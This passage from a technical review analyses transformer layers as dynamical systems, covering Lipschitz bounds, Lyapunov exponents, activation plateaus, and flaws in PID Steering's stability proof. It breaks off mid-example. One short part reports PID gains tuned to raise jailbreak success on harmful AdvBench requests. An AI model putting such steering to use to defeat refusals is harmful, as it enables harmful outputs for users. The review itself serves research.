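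Forward invariance can fail for a different reason. A continuous path can leave a region only through its edge, so it is enough to check the dynamics there, but a discrete layer can jump from inside the region to outside it. For example, the region x ≥ 0 is invariant for dx/dt = −2.5x, but one step of size 1 takes the state from 1 to −1.5. For a layer that maps x to x + f(x) and a region defined by h(x) ≥ 0, one has to check that h(x + f(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

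### Infinite time and a few dozen layers

Asymptotic stability and convergence describe what happens as time goes to infinity, but a language model stops after its last layer. If each of a model's 32 layers enlarges an error by 20%, the error in its output is 342 times the original. The error would still converge to zero in a hypothetical system that followed those 32 layers with infinitely many more, each halving the error.

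The differential equation cannot fill this gap. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues' result on when a residual network and a differential equation agree covers only a fixed time interval and bounded inputs. The network has no counterpart to the equation's behavior after that interval. In contrast, deep equilibrium models, which *Contracting Neural Networks* discusses, replace the stack of layers with a recurrent network's resting state, so convergence bears directly on their output.

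When layers differ, a stack of them can be unstable even if each layer would be stable when repeated. For example, one layer might map (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and another might map it to (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Repeating either one eventually shrinks every starting vector toward zero, but alternating between them can enlarge a vector about 4.5-fold every two layers, or 27 billion-fold in 32 layers. If every layer shrinks distances in the same norm, however, applying them in any order also shrinks distances. Marino and colleagues use a more flexible condition that lets the way of measuring distance change from step to step.

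A finite-horizon guarantee avoids the limit altogether. For two activations x and y after layer m of an N-layer model, it can take the form

‖x_N − y_N‖ ≤ L_(m+1) × L_(m+2) × … × L_N × ‖x_m − y_m‖,

where Lₖ is a Lipschitz constant of layer k. Any disturbance along the way adds its own size times the constants of the layers that remain. Each constant must hold over a region that contains both paths and the straight lines between them, so measuring the Jacobian only at the unsteered activation is not enough for a large push.

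Such a guarantee can be useful even without contraction. If 20 layers remain and each has a constant of 1.02, a push of length 1 has a final effect of at most 1.5. With constants of 1.3, the limit is 190. The product of the constants may also greatly overestimate the effect. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of layers that alternately multiply their input by 1 + a and 1 − a. With a = 0.5, 32 layers shrink an error to 1% of its original size, but a bound of 1.5 per layer guarantees only that the error grows at most 430,000-fold.

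### The sensitivity of attention

For a transformer, the constants in the product depend mainly on attention and normalization. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, a token at zero attends equally to every token. If it moves slightly, its attention shifts towards the tokens on one side, and its output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the tokens. With three one-dimensional tokens at 0, 10 and −10 and all weights equal to 1, that rate is 67. With the outer tokens at 100 and −100, it is about 6,700. The paper also proposes a version of attention based on distances, which has a finite constant for any given number of tokens, but standard language models don't use it.

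Normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded, so a finite constant exists in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that, for n tokens of length at most R, a masked attention head has a constant of at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. The bound grows with the square of the token length and the square root of the number of tokens. With ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 100 and 1,000 tokens, it is about 5,500. A second bound does not depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²), which would be about 10^87 here.

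Castin and colleagues found that the constant grew more slowly than the bound, roughly as n^(1/4), on real text of up to 100 tokens in attention layers from BERT models and an untrained GPT-2. It grew as √n on inputs they designed to be sensitive, so the growth rate in the bound can actually occur. In trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster on real text, apparently because longer inputs also had larger tokens after normalization.

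Part of this dependence on length comes from how one measures a change. If n tokens all copy one token, moving that token by 1 moves n outputs by 1 each. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is √n, but no single token moves by more than 1. Emadi measures the largest change in any one token and obtains a bound that does not depend on n. This is suitable when a method steers only the last token and only that token's final activation matters. The bound is still large, at about 2,300 for 12 heads, a width of 768, weight matrices of norm 1 and normalized entries with a typical size of 1.

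The choice of norm can reverse a conclusion. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) bounds the sensitivity of the attention weights by p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. The bound is 0.5 when two tokens share all the attention equally, 0.03 when the largest weights are 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.001 when 1,000 tokens share the attention equally. In Emadi's norm, equal attention is the most sensitive case, because many tiny changes in the weights can add up to a large shift of attention. A claim that a layer is stable therefore has to include the norm. For steering, the norm should reflect which tokens matter.

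### Normalization and the limits of a layer bound

Normalization divides a vector by its size, so a small change to a short vector can change the output greatly. Without a safeguard, the Lipschitz constant of normalization is infinite near zero. Emadi shows that LayerNorm, which adds a small number ε to the variance before dividing, has a constant of at most γ/√ε, where γ is its largest scale weight. With γ = 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 316.

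The Lipschitz constant of normalization is much smaller if vectors stay away from zero. For vectors of length at least r, dividing by the length has constant 1/r. *ModHiFi* (2025) reports minimum lengths between 0.2 and 60 before normalization, across several language models on 100 instruction samples. In a model of width 4,096, RMSNorm also multiplies by 64, so with γ = 1 its constant would be 320 at a minimum length of 0.2 and about 1.07 at 60. A bound for a specific layer and a realistic region can therefore be hundreds of times smaller than a bound for all inputs.

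Emadi combines these pieces into a bound for a whole layer of the GPT and Llama kind:

(1 + L_norm L_attention)(1 + L_norm L_feed-forward).

This bound is always at least 1, so it can limit growth but never prove contraction. An update with a Lipschitz constant of 0.3 could stretch or shrink distances, so proving contraction requires knowing the direction of the updates as well as their size.

The architecture also limits contraction. Apart from the effect of the small constant ε, normalization discards a vector's length, so an attention block computes the same update for a set of activations X and for 1.1X. Adding the same update to both leaves the distance between them unchanged in any norm, so no single block of this kind can contract all distances, though several in a row might. Normalization also bounds the size of every update, so two activations that start far enough apart must still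 be far apart after the last layer. An ordinary model of this kind can therefore contract only within a limited region, unless a controller supplies the contraction.

### What small constants cost

One can instead train a transformer to have a small Lipschitz constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training and removed normalization. They also had to change the residual connection. If a block has a constant of 1, x + block(x) can double distances at every layer, so they used

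(1 − 1/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

for a model with N layers. This is an Euler step of size 1/N for dx/dt = block(x) − x, and it does not enlarge distances if the block doesn't.

A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly on web text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the weight limits until the bound on the constant reached 10^264, and they trained on four times as many tokens. The true constant is probably far smaller. The largest activation entry in one batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case. But a steering guarantee would have to use the bound, and 10^264 is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

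The constraint hurt performance much less on an easier task. A three-layer model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, better than the 1.47 of a larger baseline that may not have been well tuned. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz constraint improved how well language models learn "impossible languages", artificial languages with rules unlike those of human languages. Constraints can help in some settings, but neither result shows that a general-purpose language model can combine a small constant with competitive performance.

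Input-to-state stability demands even more. Marino and colleagues guarantee the incremental version for their drone controller if

(α₂ + F) × 2(1 − 1/D) c/√(σ² + ε) × (α₁ + A) < 1.

Here α₁ and α₂ multiply the residual connections, F and A bound the sensitivity of the feed-forward and attention blocks, D is the width, c is the largest normalization scale, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of a token's entries. The paper sets ε to about 0.1, far above its usual value, and keeps α₁ and α₂ below 1. With ordinary residual connections (α₁ = α₂ = 1), c = 1 and σ close to 0, the left-hand side of the condition is about 6.3 for a wide model, even if the attention and feed-forward blocks contribute nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a transformer that fails it may still be stable. It also concerns successive time steps of the drone's flight, not successive layers.

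## How trained language models respond to small changes in activations

Worst-case Lipschitz bounds can greatly overestimate how sensitive a trained model is to changes in the activations it produces on ordinary text, so researchers have measured the sensitivity at those activations. Some multiply the Jacobians of successive layers to see how fast tiny changes grow. Others change an activation by a finite amount and record how far the output moves.

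### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The product of the Jacobians of K successive layers turns a small change before the first of them into the resulting change after the last. The largest singular value of a matrix, σ_max, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

Λ = (1/K) log σ_max(J_K ⋯ J₂J₁),

the average logarithmic growth per layer in the most stretched direction. An exponent of 0.1 means growth of about 10.5% per layer, or 25-fold over 32 layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define one exponent for every singular value of the product, so a model can have positive exponents in some directions and negative ones in others.

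Several layers together can have a much smaller exponent per layer than each layer has alone. Suppose one layer multiplies x by 4 and y by 0.5, and the next multiplies x by 0.5 and y by 4. Each layer alone has an exponent of log 4 ≈ 1.39, but together they double both x and y, which gives an exponent of (log 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 per layer.

Raw growth can also mislead, because the residual stream itself usually gets longer with depth and every block reads a rescaled copy of it. If a layer triples a change but also doubles the vector, the next block receives a change only 1.5 times as large. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, therefore subtracts the growth of the residual norm:

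relative exponent of layer k = log σₖ − log(‖xₖ₊₁‖ / ‖xₖ‖).

In the example, this is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 instead of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

Farid measured these exponents at public training checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M:

| Before training → after training | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
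| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Coherence is the logarithmic growth through the whole stack divided by the sum of each layer's maximum logarithmic growth. It is 1 if each layer's most stretched direction is also the one that the next layer stretches most, and it is 0.25 in the two-layer example above.

Training made every layer more expansive overall, although the last layer of Pythia-70M became less expansive early on. By the end of training, a typical layer of Pythia-160M stretched some direction almost nine times as much as it lengthened the residual stream. These layers do not contract ordinary distances, so a guarantee that requires contraction at every layer does not hold for either model. The exponent of the whole stack changed much less, and in Pythia-70M it settled within the first 3% of training.

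Because coherence is low, multiplying the layers' separate maxima greatly overestimates the total growth. In Pythia-160M, that product is in the tens of trillions, but the whole stack stretches a small change by at most about 1,050 times. Farid's averages imply that the residual stream's norm itself grew by a factor of a few hundred over the same twelve layers, so the most stretched change grew only about fourfold relative to the stream (between 1.3-fold and 11-fold, given rounding in the averages). A bound that multiplies layer constants would not show how small this growth is, which is a good reason to measure the product of the Jacobians directly.

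The measurements used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each. Farid leaves open whether larger models follow the same pattern.

### Jacobians of larger models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. Every layer amplified small changes in some directions. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, 17–30% of the eigenvalues were above 1 in absolute value. Eigenvalues can understate how much a layer amplifies a change. For example, a layer that maps (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) has no eigenvalue above 0.5 but more than doubles the size of a change along y.

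In OLMo, as in the Pythia models, the stretching in one layer did not align with the stretching in the next. The 64 directions into which a layer wrote most strongly overlapped with the 64 directions to which the next layer was most sensitive only about as much as random directions would. This was already true of OLMo before training, so training alone does not explain it.

The product of Llama's Jacobians from the first layer to the last had an effective rank of 6.7. Effective rank counts directions, weighting each by its share of the total squared stretching. Gemma's was 5.9, and OLMo's fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it. A direction can have a small share without shrinking, so Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from end to end is too strong. If seven directions grew 1,000-fold and the other 4,089 doubled,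 the effective rank would still be about seven. Still, a few directions dominate the response to small changes in the early layers, and a steering vector with no component along them would have a relatively weak effect.

These Jacobians describe a token with no context, which attends only to itself. They therefore leave out how a change to one token redirects attention among the others. The eigenvalues also come from Jacobians averaged over the samples, and Ostrow and colleagues found in four open models that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual ones. (This also matters for controllers that reuse one Jacobian across prompts.)

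Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, kept the context and measured each kind of block separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Attention and feed-forward blocks could both amplify changes at every layer, but normalization counteracted this. When the team slightly perturbed a token's starting vector, the change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

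In the level stretch, the change was almost exactly proportional to the initial perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 (perfect proportionality would give 1). The product of the Jacobians is therefore a good approximation of the layers' effect on small enough perturbations.

How this growth varies with depth is less certain. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for Llama-type models, with perturbations mostly shrinking in shallow layers and growing in deep ones. The disagreement may arise because the paper uses its own measure, which adjusts for differences in activation size across layers. A claim that some layers are safer to steer than others therefore depends on how one measures growth.

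### Stable regions in the residual stream

The Jacobian at a single activation cannot show how the output responds to larger changes. In a 2024 *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel described "activation plateaus" in GPT-2. When they moved a real activation in a random direction, the output hardly changed at first. When they started from a random point, it changed immediately. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes the same contrast for random points drawn from the distribution of real activations. The plateaus therefore seem to depend on finer structure than the mean and spread of the activations.

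Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They took two prompts with activations A and B at the last token after the first layer, replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. For two prompts with different continuations, such as one ending in "the street was very" and one ending in "the street was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped near the middle and then stayed nearly constant again. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly even rate.

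The team interprets this to mean that activation space is divided into stable regions, with similar prompts in the same region. A path that appeared to cross one boundary switched the signs of hundreds or thousands of feed-forward gates, so the regions are not pieces on which the network is exactly linear.

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was gentler but still present when they replaced the activation after layer 7. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

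A plateau is flat compared with the jump but can still have a nonzero slope, so plateaus are compatible with the proportional response that Jaca and colleagues found for tiny changes.

### Error correction and feature directions

The plateaus may result from error correction. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features, or concepts, than their vectors have entries, using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each active feature then causes small false signals along the directions of other features, and the model must suppress these while passing on real signals. If the plateaus do come from this suppression, the model should be more sensitive to changes along individual feature directions than to changes along mixtures of them.

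Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They did this for single directions and for mixtures of two. If a and b are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each as a fraction of the amount that reaches the threshold alone, then the mixture reaches the threshold when

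aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, an equal mixture needs 0.71 of each amount, the same overall push as a single direction. Mixtures need a larger push as p increases. As p approaches infinity, the two directions' thresholds become independent, and the mixture needs the full amount of each.

For directions found by contrasting two sets of prompts, which is how many steering vectors are made, the median p was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B. For random directions, and for differences between randomly paired activations, it was 2.02. The exponent stayed above 2 for contrastive directions in five other models and when the team changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of response. (Gemma-2-9B also had plateaus in these tests, although Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception.)

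The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect may be larger because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3–3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

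They also suggest that the plateaus may reflect a general robustness that the model learned in training, or that layers may return activations to a curved surface on which real activations lie. Either would make a small push fade without any mechanism that detects individual features. The plateaus matter for steering whatever their cause.

### How stretching layers can give flat responses

Stable regions can exist even though the Jacobian measurements found stretching at every layer, partly because the layers stretch different directions. If the two layers in the earlier example shrink the other coordinate to 0.1 of its size instead of 0.5, each still stretches one direction fourfold, but together they shrink every change to 0.4 of its size.

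Another part of the explanation is that a Lyapunov exponent describes the most sensitive direction, and a random push has only a small component along it. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. A steering vector is not random, so it may have a larger component along a sensitive direction.

The sudden jump has a different cause, because no linear map can produce one. Consider ten identical layers, each of which maps a number x to

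x + 0.3(x − x³).

Each layer multiplies small changes by 0.4 near −1 and 1, and by 1.3 near 0. An activation at −1 stays there, and if we push it by 0.5, it ends within 0.001 of −1. A push of 0.9 takes it to −0.87, and a push of 1.1 takes it to +0.87. The output therefore hardly depends on the strength of the push except near 0, where small differences grow and activations on either side move apart.

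In this example, the slope at −1 does not predict the jump. The slope through all ten layers is about 0.0001, so a controller that extrapolated from it would apply a push of about 10,000 to raise the output by 1, although a push of 1 is enough. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the output can be insensitive to small changes in most directions but sensitive to them in a few.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) tracks how layers transform simple curves in activation space and reports direct evidence of separate basins that attract nearby activations, including some along steering directions. This seems to conflict with the results of Mudarisov and colleagues, who found few resting directions that attracted activations from all sides. However, their search used a simplified equation, and a region can hold activations for a few dozen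 layers without containing a resting point.

Clustering of tokens through attention is a less likely explanation. Farid measured how closely the tokens in a prompt point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 with random weights, this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over twelve layers, as the mean-field model predicts. In trained GPT-2, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Training sharpens stable regions, but the trained model showed no such rise in token alignment across layers.

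### Steering strength and its effects

If a steering vector moves activations from one region into another, its effect should be small up to some strength and then rise suddenly. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post by Shinkle and Heimersheim, notes that plateaus may have implications for steering. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, adjusting the steering strength so that activations crossed between basins made a model more likely to switch to the target language than using a fixed strength did.

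Yet some studies find that the effect of steering rises steadily with strength. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) used models that imitated survey respondents and steered them towards gratitude or a feeling of lacking control. As the strength increased, the measured feeling kept changing in the same direction. At the highest strength, however, only 72% of the answers in the gratitude test and 77% in the lack-of-control test were still usable.

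This result is an average over about 100 simulated respondents, and sudden jumps can disappear in an average. Suppose the response to each prompt changes abruptly at its own steering strength, and these strengths are spread evenly between 2 and 6. The average effect then rises in a straight line from 2 to 6, although no single prompt produces that pattern. Distinguishing gradual responses from jumps requires plotting each prompt separately, using small increases in strength.

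Context can also change the response curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, where the model works within a larger program. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering had a larger effect in agents than in chat at one steering strength and a smaller effect at another. Measuring the effect at a single strength therefore cannot show whether the curve has shifted or become steeper or flatter.

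A gain measured on one prompt at one strength may therefore be wrong for other prompts or strengths. Feedback helps if the controller can measure the response and correct its next push, but with only a few dozen layers, it has few chances to correct after a sudden jump.

### Fitting the motion from layer to layer

Another approach is to fit how real activations move from layer to layer. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles through Pythia-160M. For each token in the vocabulary, such as "dog", he averaged the residual stream at each depth over all positions where that token came next. This gave 25,268 paths, one per token, each with 13 points, one per depth.

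For each of the 12 transitions between depths, Quemy fitted

next state = current state + drift(current state) + noise.

The drift is the part of the step that depends on the current state. He tried an affine drift (a matrix times the state, plus a fixed vector), a quadratic drift, and the average step of the 64 nearest neighbours. He then scored the predictions on tokens left out of the fit.

With each state reduced to 16 numbers, the quadratic drift fit better than the affine one at every transition, explaining a median of 83% of the variation in steps compared with 69%. But most of that advantage came from the reduction. Quemy built an artificial flow that was exactly affine in all 768 dimensions, and it reproduced 88% of the advantage in the reduced space.

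At full width, he estimated the non-affine share of a step by adding a small neural network to the affine fit. He corrected the estimate by planting a known nonlinear term and checking how much of it the network captured. The non-affine share was 3.4% for the averaged paths. For 64,000 individual states, the median across transitions was 16.7%, with a range of 2% to 25%. Averaging over contexts cancels much of the nonlinearity. Steering acts on individual states, so the higher figure is the relevant one. That figure was still measured on ordinary text, and steering may push activations to places where an affine fit works less well.

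Quemy also tested whether the drift runs downhill on some landscape, which would be a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. The best landscape he found accounted for 55–96% of what the quadratic drift explained, depending on the transition. The remaining 4–45% was rotational, which no landscape could produce. These shares depend on the settings of the fit, and the reduction to 16 numbers can create an apparent rotation of up to 23%.

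A system with rotation can still be stable, because a point can spiral inwards. But rotation makes an Euler step riskier, as in the earlier example of the circling point. Fernando and Guitchounts also report rotation. About 98% of the eigenvalues of their average Jacobians come in complex pairs, but this is weak evidence of anything special, because a large matrix of independent random numbers has a similar share.

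Quemy found clear evidence against the idea that the layers of Pythia-160M move tokens towards places where tokens are more common. If they did, the drift would point at least partly in the direction of increasing density, as it did for every token in artificial flows built to behave this way. In Pythia-160M it did so for only 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when Quemy paired each step with another token's density gradient. This counts against a simple explanation of error correction, in which each layer pushes activations towards the most crowded nearby region. It does not rule out stable regions, because he followed ordinary paths and did not test whether perturbed activations return to them.

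The fitted equations also failed when Quemy chained them. Starting from real initial states, the simulated tokens had only 53% of the real spread halfway through the model, probably because he drew fresh noise at every layer, while a real token keeps much of its deviation from the fitted drift. When each simulated token kept the deviations of one real token along its whole path, the spread was 93–119% of the real spread, except after the final transition. A controller that treats errors at successive layers as independent would therefore underestimate the accumulated error.

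These results provide little evidence about whether a transformer follows a smooth differential equation, because Quemy fitted each transition separately. The fits would work equally well if neighbouring layers computed unrelated functions.

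## Steering across layers with a PID controller

Trained layers amplify some changes and shrink others, so a steering vector may reach the output much stronger or weaker than intended. A feedback controller can repeatedly measure the remaining error and correct it. In October 2025, Nguyen and colleagues introduced PID Steering, which applies a standard industrial controller across the layers of a language model. They derive the method from a differential equation and offer a proof that it is input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause a bounded steering error.

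### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Suppose a heater should hold a room at 20 °C. The error is 20 minus the current temperature. A proportional controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the error, for example at 500 watts per degree. If the room loses 1,000 watts to the cold outside, it settles at 18 °C, because the heater only supplies 1,000 watts when the error is 2 degrees. Engineers call this remaining 2-degree error the steady-state error.

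An integral term adds up past errors and keeps raising the power until the error is gone. But the accumulated sum is still positive when the room reaches 20 °C, so the temperature overshoots. A derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and cuts the power early if the room is warming quickly. The full PID law is

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt,

where e is the error, u is the correction, and the three constants are the gains.

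In PID Steering, the error r(k) at layer k is the mean activation on prompts with the desired property minus the mean on prompts without it. The steering vector is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

If the error along some direction is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 at the first three layers, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 0.6 + 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.77.

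With only the proportional term, u(k) is the difference in means times a constant, which is ordinary vector addition. Nguyen and colleagues therefore interpret existing steering methods as proportional controllers. The formulas match, but a proportional controller responds to the error that remains after its earlier corrections. Ordinary steering measures both means in the unsteered model, so its vector at layer 20 is the same whether or not steering at layer 10 worked. The interpretation fits sequential methods better, because they steer the source prompts at one layer before measuring the error at the next. It also fits directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a chosen direction. This is proportional control with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of zero, and it responds to the current activation.

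### From the continuous equation to the error recursion

For vector addition, the continuous model is

dx/dt = f(x + u, t) − x.

As in the unsteered case, an Euler step of size 1 returns the layer map f_k, here applied to the steered activation x(k) + u(k). The equation provides the terms of PID control, but one could write the discrete law without it.

The stability analysis uses only the discrete layers. Nguyen and colleagues take pairs of prompts, one with the desired property and one without, and replace each layer map with its Jacobian at the desired activation. Averaging over the pairs gives

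e(k+1) = A(k)[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k),

where e is the average error, A(k) is the average Jacobian, and the disturbance w(k) contains everything the linear average leaves out.

With a proportional gain p, the correction is u = p e, and the recursion becomes e(k+1) = (1 − p)A(k)e(k) + w(k). In one dimension, with A = 1.5 and a constant disturbance of 0.1, a gain of 0.5 leaves a steady-state error of 0.1/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4. A gain of 1 leaves an error of 0.1, because it cancels the whole average error before each layer, leaving only the new disturbance. An integral term can remove this remaining error by building up a constant correction that cancels the disturbance.

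### The stability condition

Let M be an upper bound on the norms of the average Jacobians, and let q be an upper bound on the norm of (1 − p)A(k), which one can take to be M|1 − p|. The theorem for proportional-integral control requires q < 1 and

q + Mh < 1,

where h is the size of the integral gain. For M = 1.5 and p = 0.5, q is 0.75, so h must be below 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Larger Jacobians leave much less room:

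| M | Proportional gain p | q | Allowed integral gain h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | below 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 7.4 | 0.9 | 0.74 | below 0.035 |
| 7.4 | 1 | 0 | below 0.14 |

With p = 0, the condition requires M < 1, so every average Jacobian would have to shrink all changes. But individual layers of trained models stretch some directions. Averaging Jacobians that stretch different directions can reduce the norm, but not necessarily to below 1.

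The published proof contains an algebraic error. It bounds the sizes of the average and accumulated errors jointly, using the matrix with rows (q, Mh) and (1, 1). Both sizes would decay if the eigenvalues of this matrix were below 1. Nguyen and colleagues use q + Mh as its determinant, but the determinant is q − Mh, and one eigenvalue is above 1 for every positive Mh. With q = 0.75 and h = 0.1, that eigenvalue is 1.28. Integral control works by pushing against the accumulated error, but the proof bounds only sizes and so loses the direction of the push.

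The theorem is also false as stated. A one-dimensional model in which every layer has A = −1 is a counterexample. With p = 1 and h = 0.5, q + Mh = 0.5, which satisfies the condition, but the error eventually grows by 37% per layer because each layer reverses the correction. A negative integral gain fails in the same way when A is positive.

The condition is correct in the narrower case where all layers share one symmetric Jacobian with positive eigenvalues and the integral gain is positive. Each eigenvector direction then evolves separately, and the error decays to zero. A residual layer's Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of its update, so small updates do not reverse directions. But trained layers have large, asymmetric Jacobians that vary across layers, and the theorem would need a new proof to cover them.

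### The gains used in the experiments

At p = 1, Nguyen and colleagues report stability intervals for the integral gain of −0.23 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B-it and −0.1355 to 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B. Since q is 0 at p = 1, the limits equal 1/M, so M is about 4.3 for the 9B model and 7.4 for the 2B model. Negative gains in these intervals produce instability even in the simple case with positive eigenvalues. For the same values of M, the proportional gain must lie between 0.77 and 1.23 in the 9B model and between 0.86 and 1.14 in the 2B model.

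Nguyen and colleagues tested gains well outside those ranges, including a proportional gain of 0. They varied all three gains on a jailbreaking task and a toxicity task. Small integral gains improved the results on both tasks, but large ones made results worse when the proportional gain was small. A derivative gain of 0.01 to 0.05 reversed most of that decline.

The linear theory predicts problems for large integral gains and small proportional ones, but it does not predict the repair. In one dimension with A = 1.5, p = 0, and integral and derivative gains of 0.05, the error still grows by about 24% per layer. The method therefore works in settings where neither the theorem nor its underlying linear model predicts stability.

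One possible reason is that the condition concerns absolute errors, so an error that grows only as fast as the residual stream counts as instability. Another is that the layers may stretch the steering direction much less than M allows.

The evidence for the derivative term is weak too. At the integral gain with the fastest predicted convergence, 0.056, raising the derivative gain from 0 to 0.01 increased the jailbreak success rate on Gemma-2-9B-it from 76.61% to 78.53%. The test set was a fifth of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, so the increase is about two requests out of 104.

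### Steady states in a network that ends

Integral control removes a steady-state error, but a model with a few dozen layers may never reach a steady state. Take the one-dimensional case again, with A = 1.5, p = 0.5, a constant disturbance of 0.1 and a starting error of 1. Both integral gains below satisfy the stability condition, and the smaller is the one that Nguyen and colleagues' formula, (1 − q)²/(4M), gives for the fastest convergence:

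| Layers passed | Error, proportional only | Error, integral gain 0.0104 | Error, integral gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.27 | −0.65 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The smaller gain works very well. The larger one overshoots badly, and after 16 layers it is no better than proportional control. Adding a derivative gain of 0.1 reduces its first overshoot only from 0.66 to 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger, but the proof assumes that the controllers with and without the term reach the same state just before the peak, so it shows only that the term helps at that one step.

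These figures assume that the disturbance is the same at every layer. If it alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the error settles into swings of about 0.06 with or without the integral term, because the disturbance has no constant part for that term to cancel. Nguyen and colleagues allow the Jacobians and disturbances to vary, and include the variation as another source of error. They conclude that the error goes to zero only in the best case, where the Jacobians and disturbances converge to fixed values. Assuming this is hard to justify, since a trained model's first, middle and last layers behave quite differently.

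### What the disturbance term contains

The integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that lies in the range of A(k), because a correction affects the next error only after passing through the layer. If A(k) multiplies one coordinate by 1.2 and another by 0, no correction can cancel a disturbance in the second coordinate. The controller keeps summing the error there, so its correction grows at every layer. In the linear model this growth has no effect, but in a real network it moves the activation away from the region where the linear model is accurate.

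A trained layer is unlikely to multiply a coordinate by exactly zero, but a small multiplier causes nearly the same problem. If the multiplier is 0.01, cancelling a disturbance of 0.1 takes a push of 10. With an integral gain of 0.1, the accumulated push would cancel only about 3% of the disturbance within 32 layers.

The disturbance also absorbs the nonlinearity of the layers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is harmless as long as the extra terms stay bounded, and that they stay bounded because the controller keeps the errors bounded. But the controller's bound on the errors already assumes a bounded disturbance, so the argument is circular. For example, in

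e(k+1) = 0.75 e(k) + 0.5 e(k)²,

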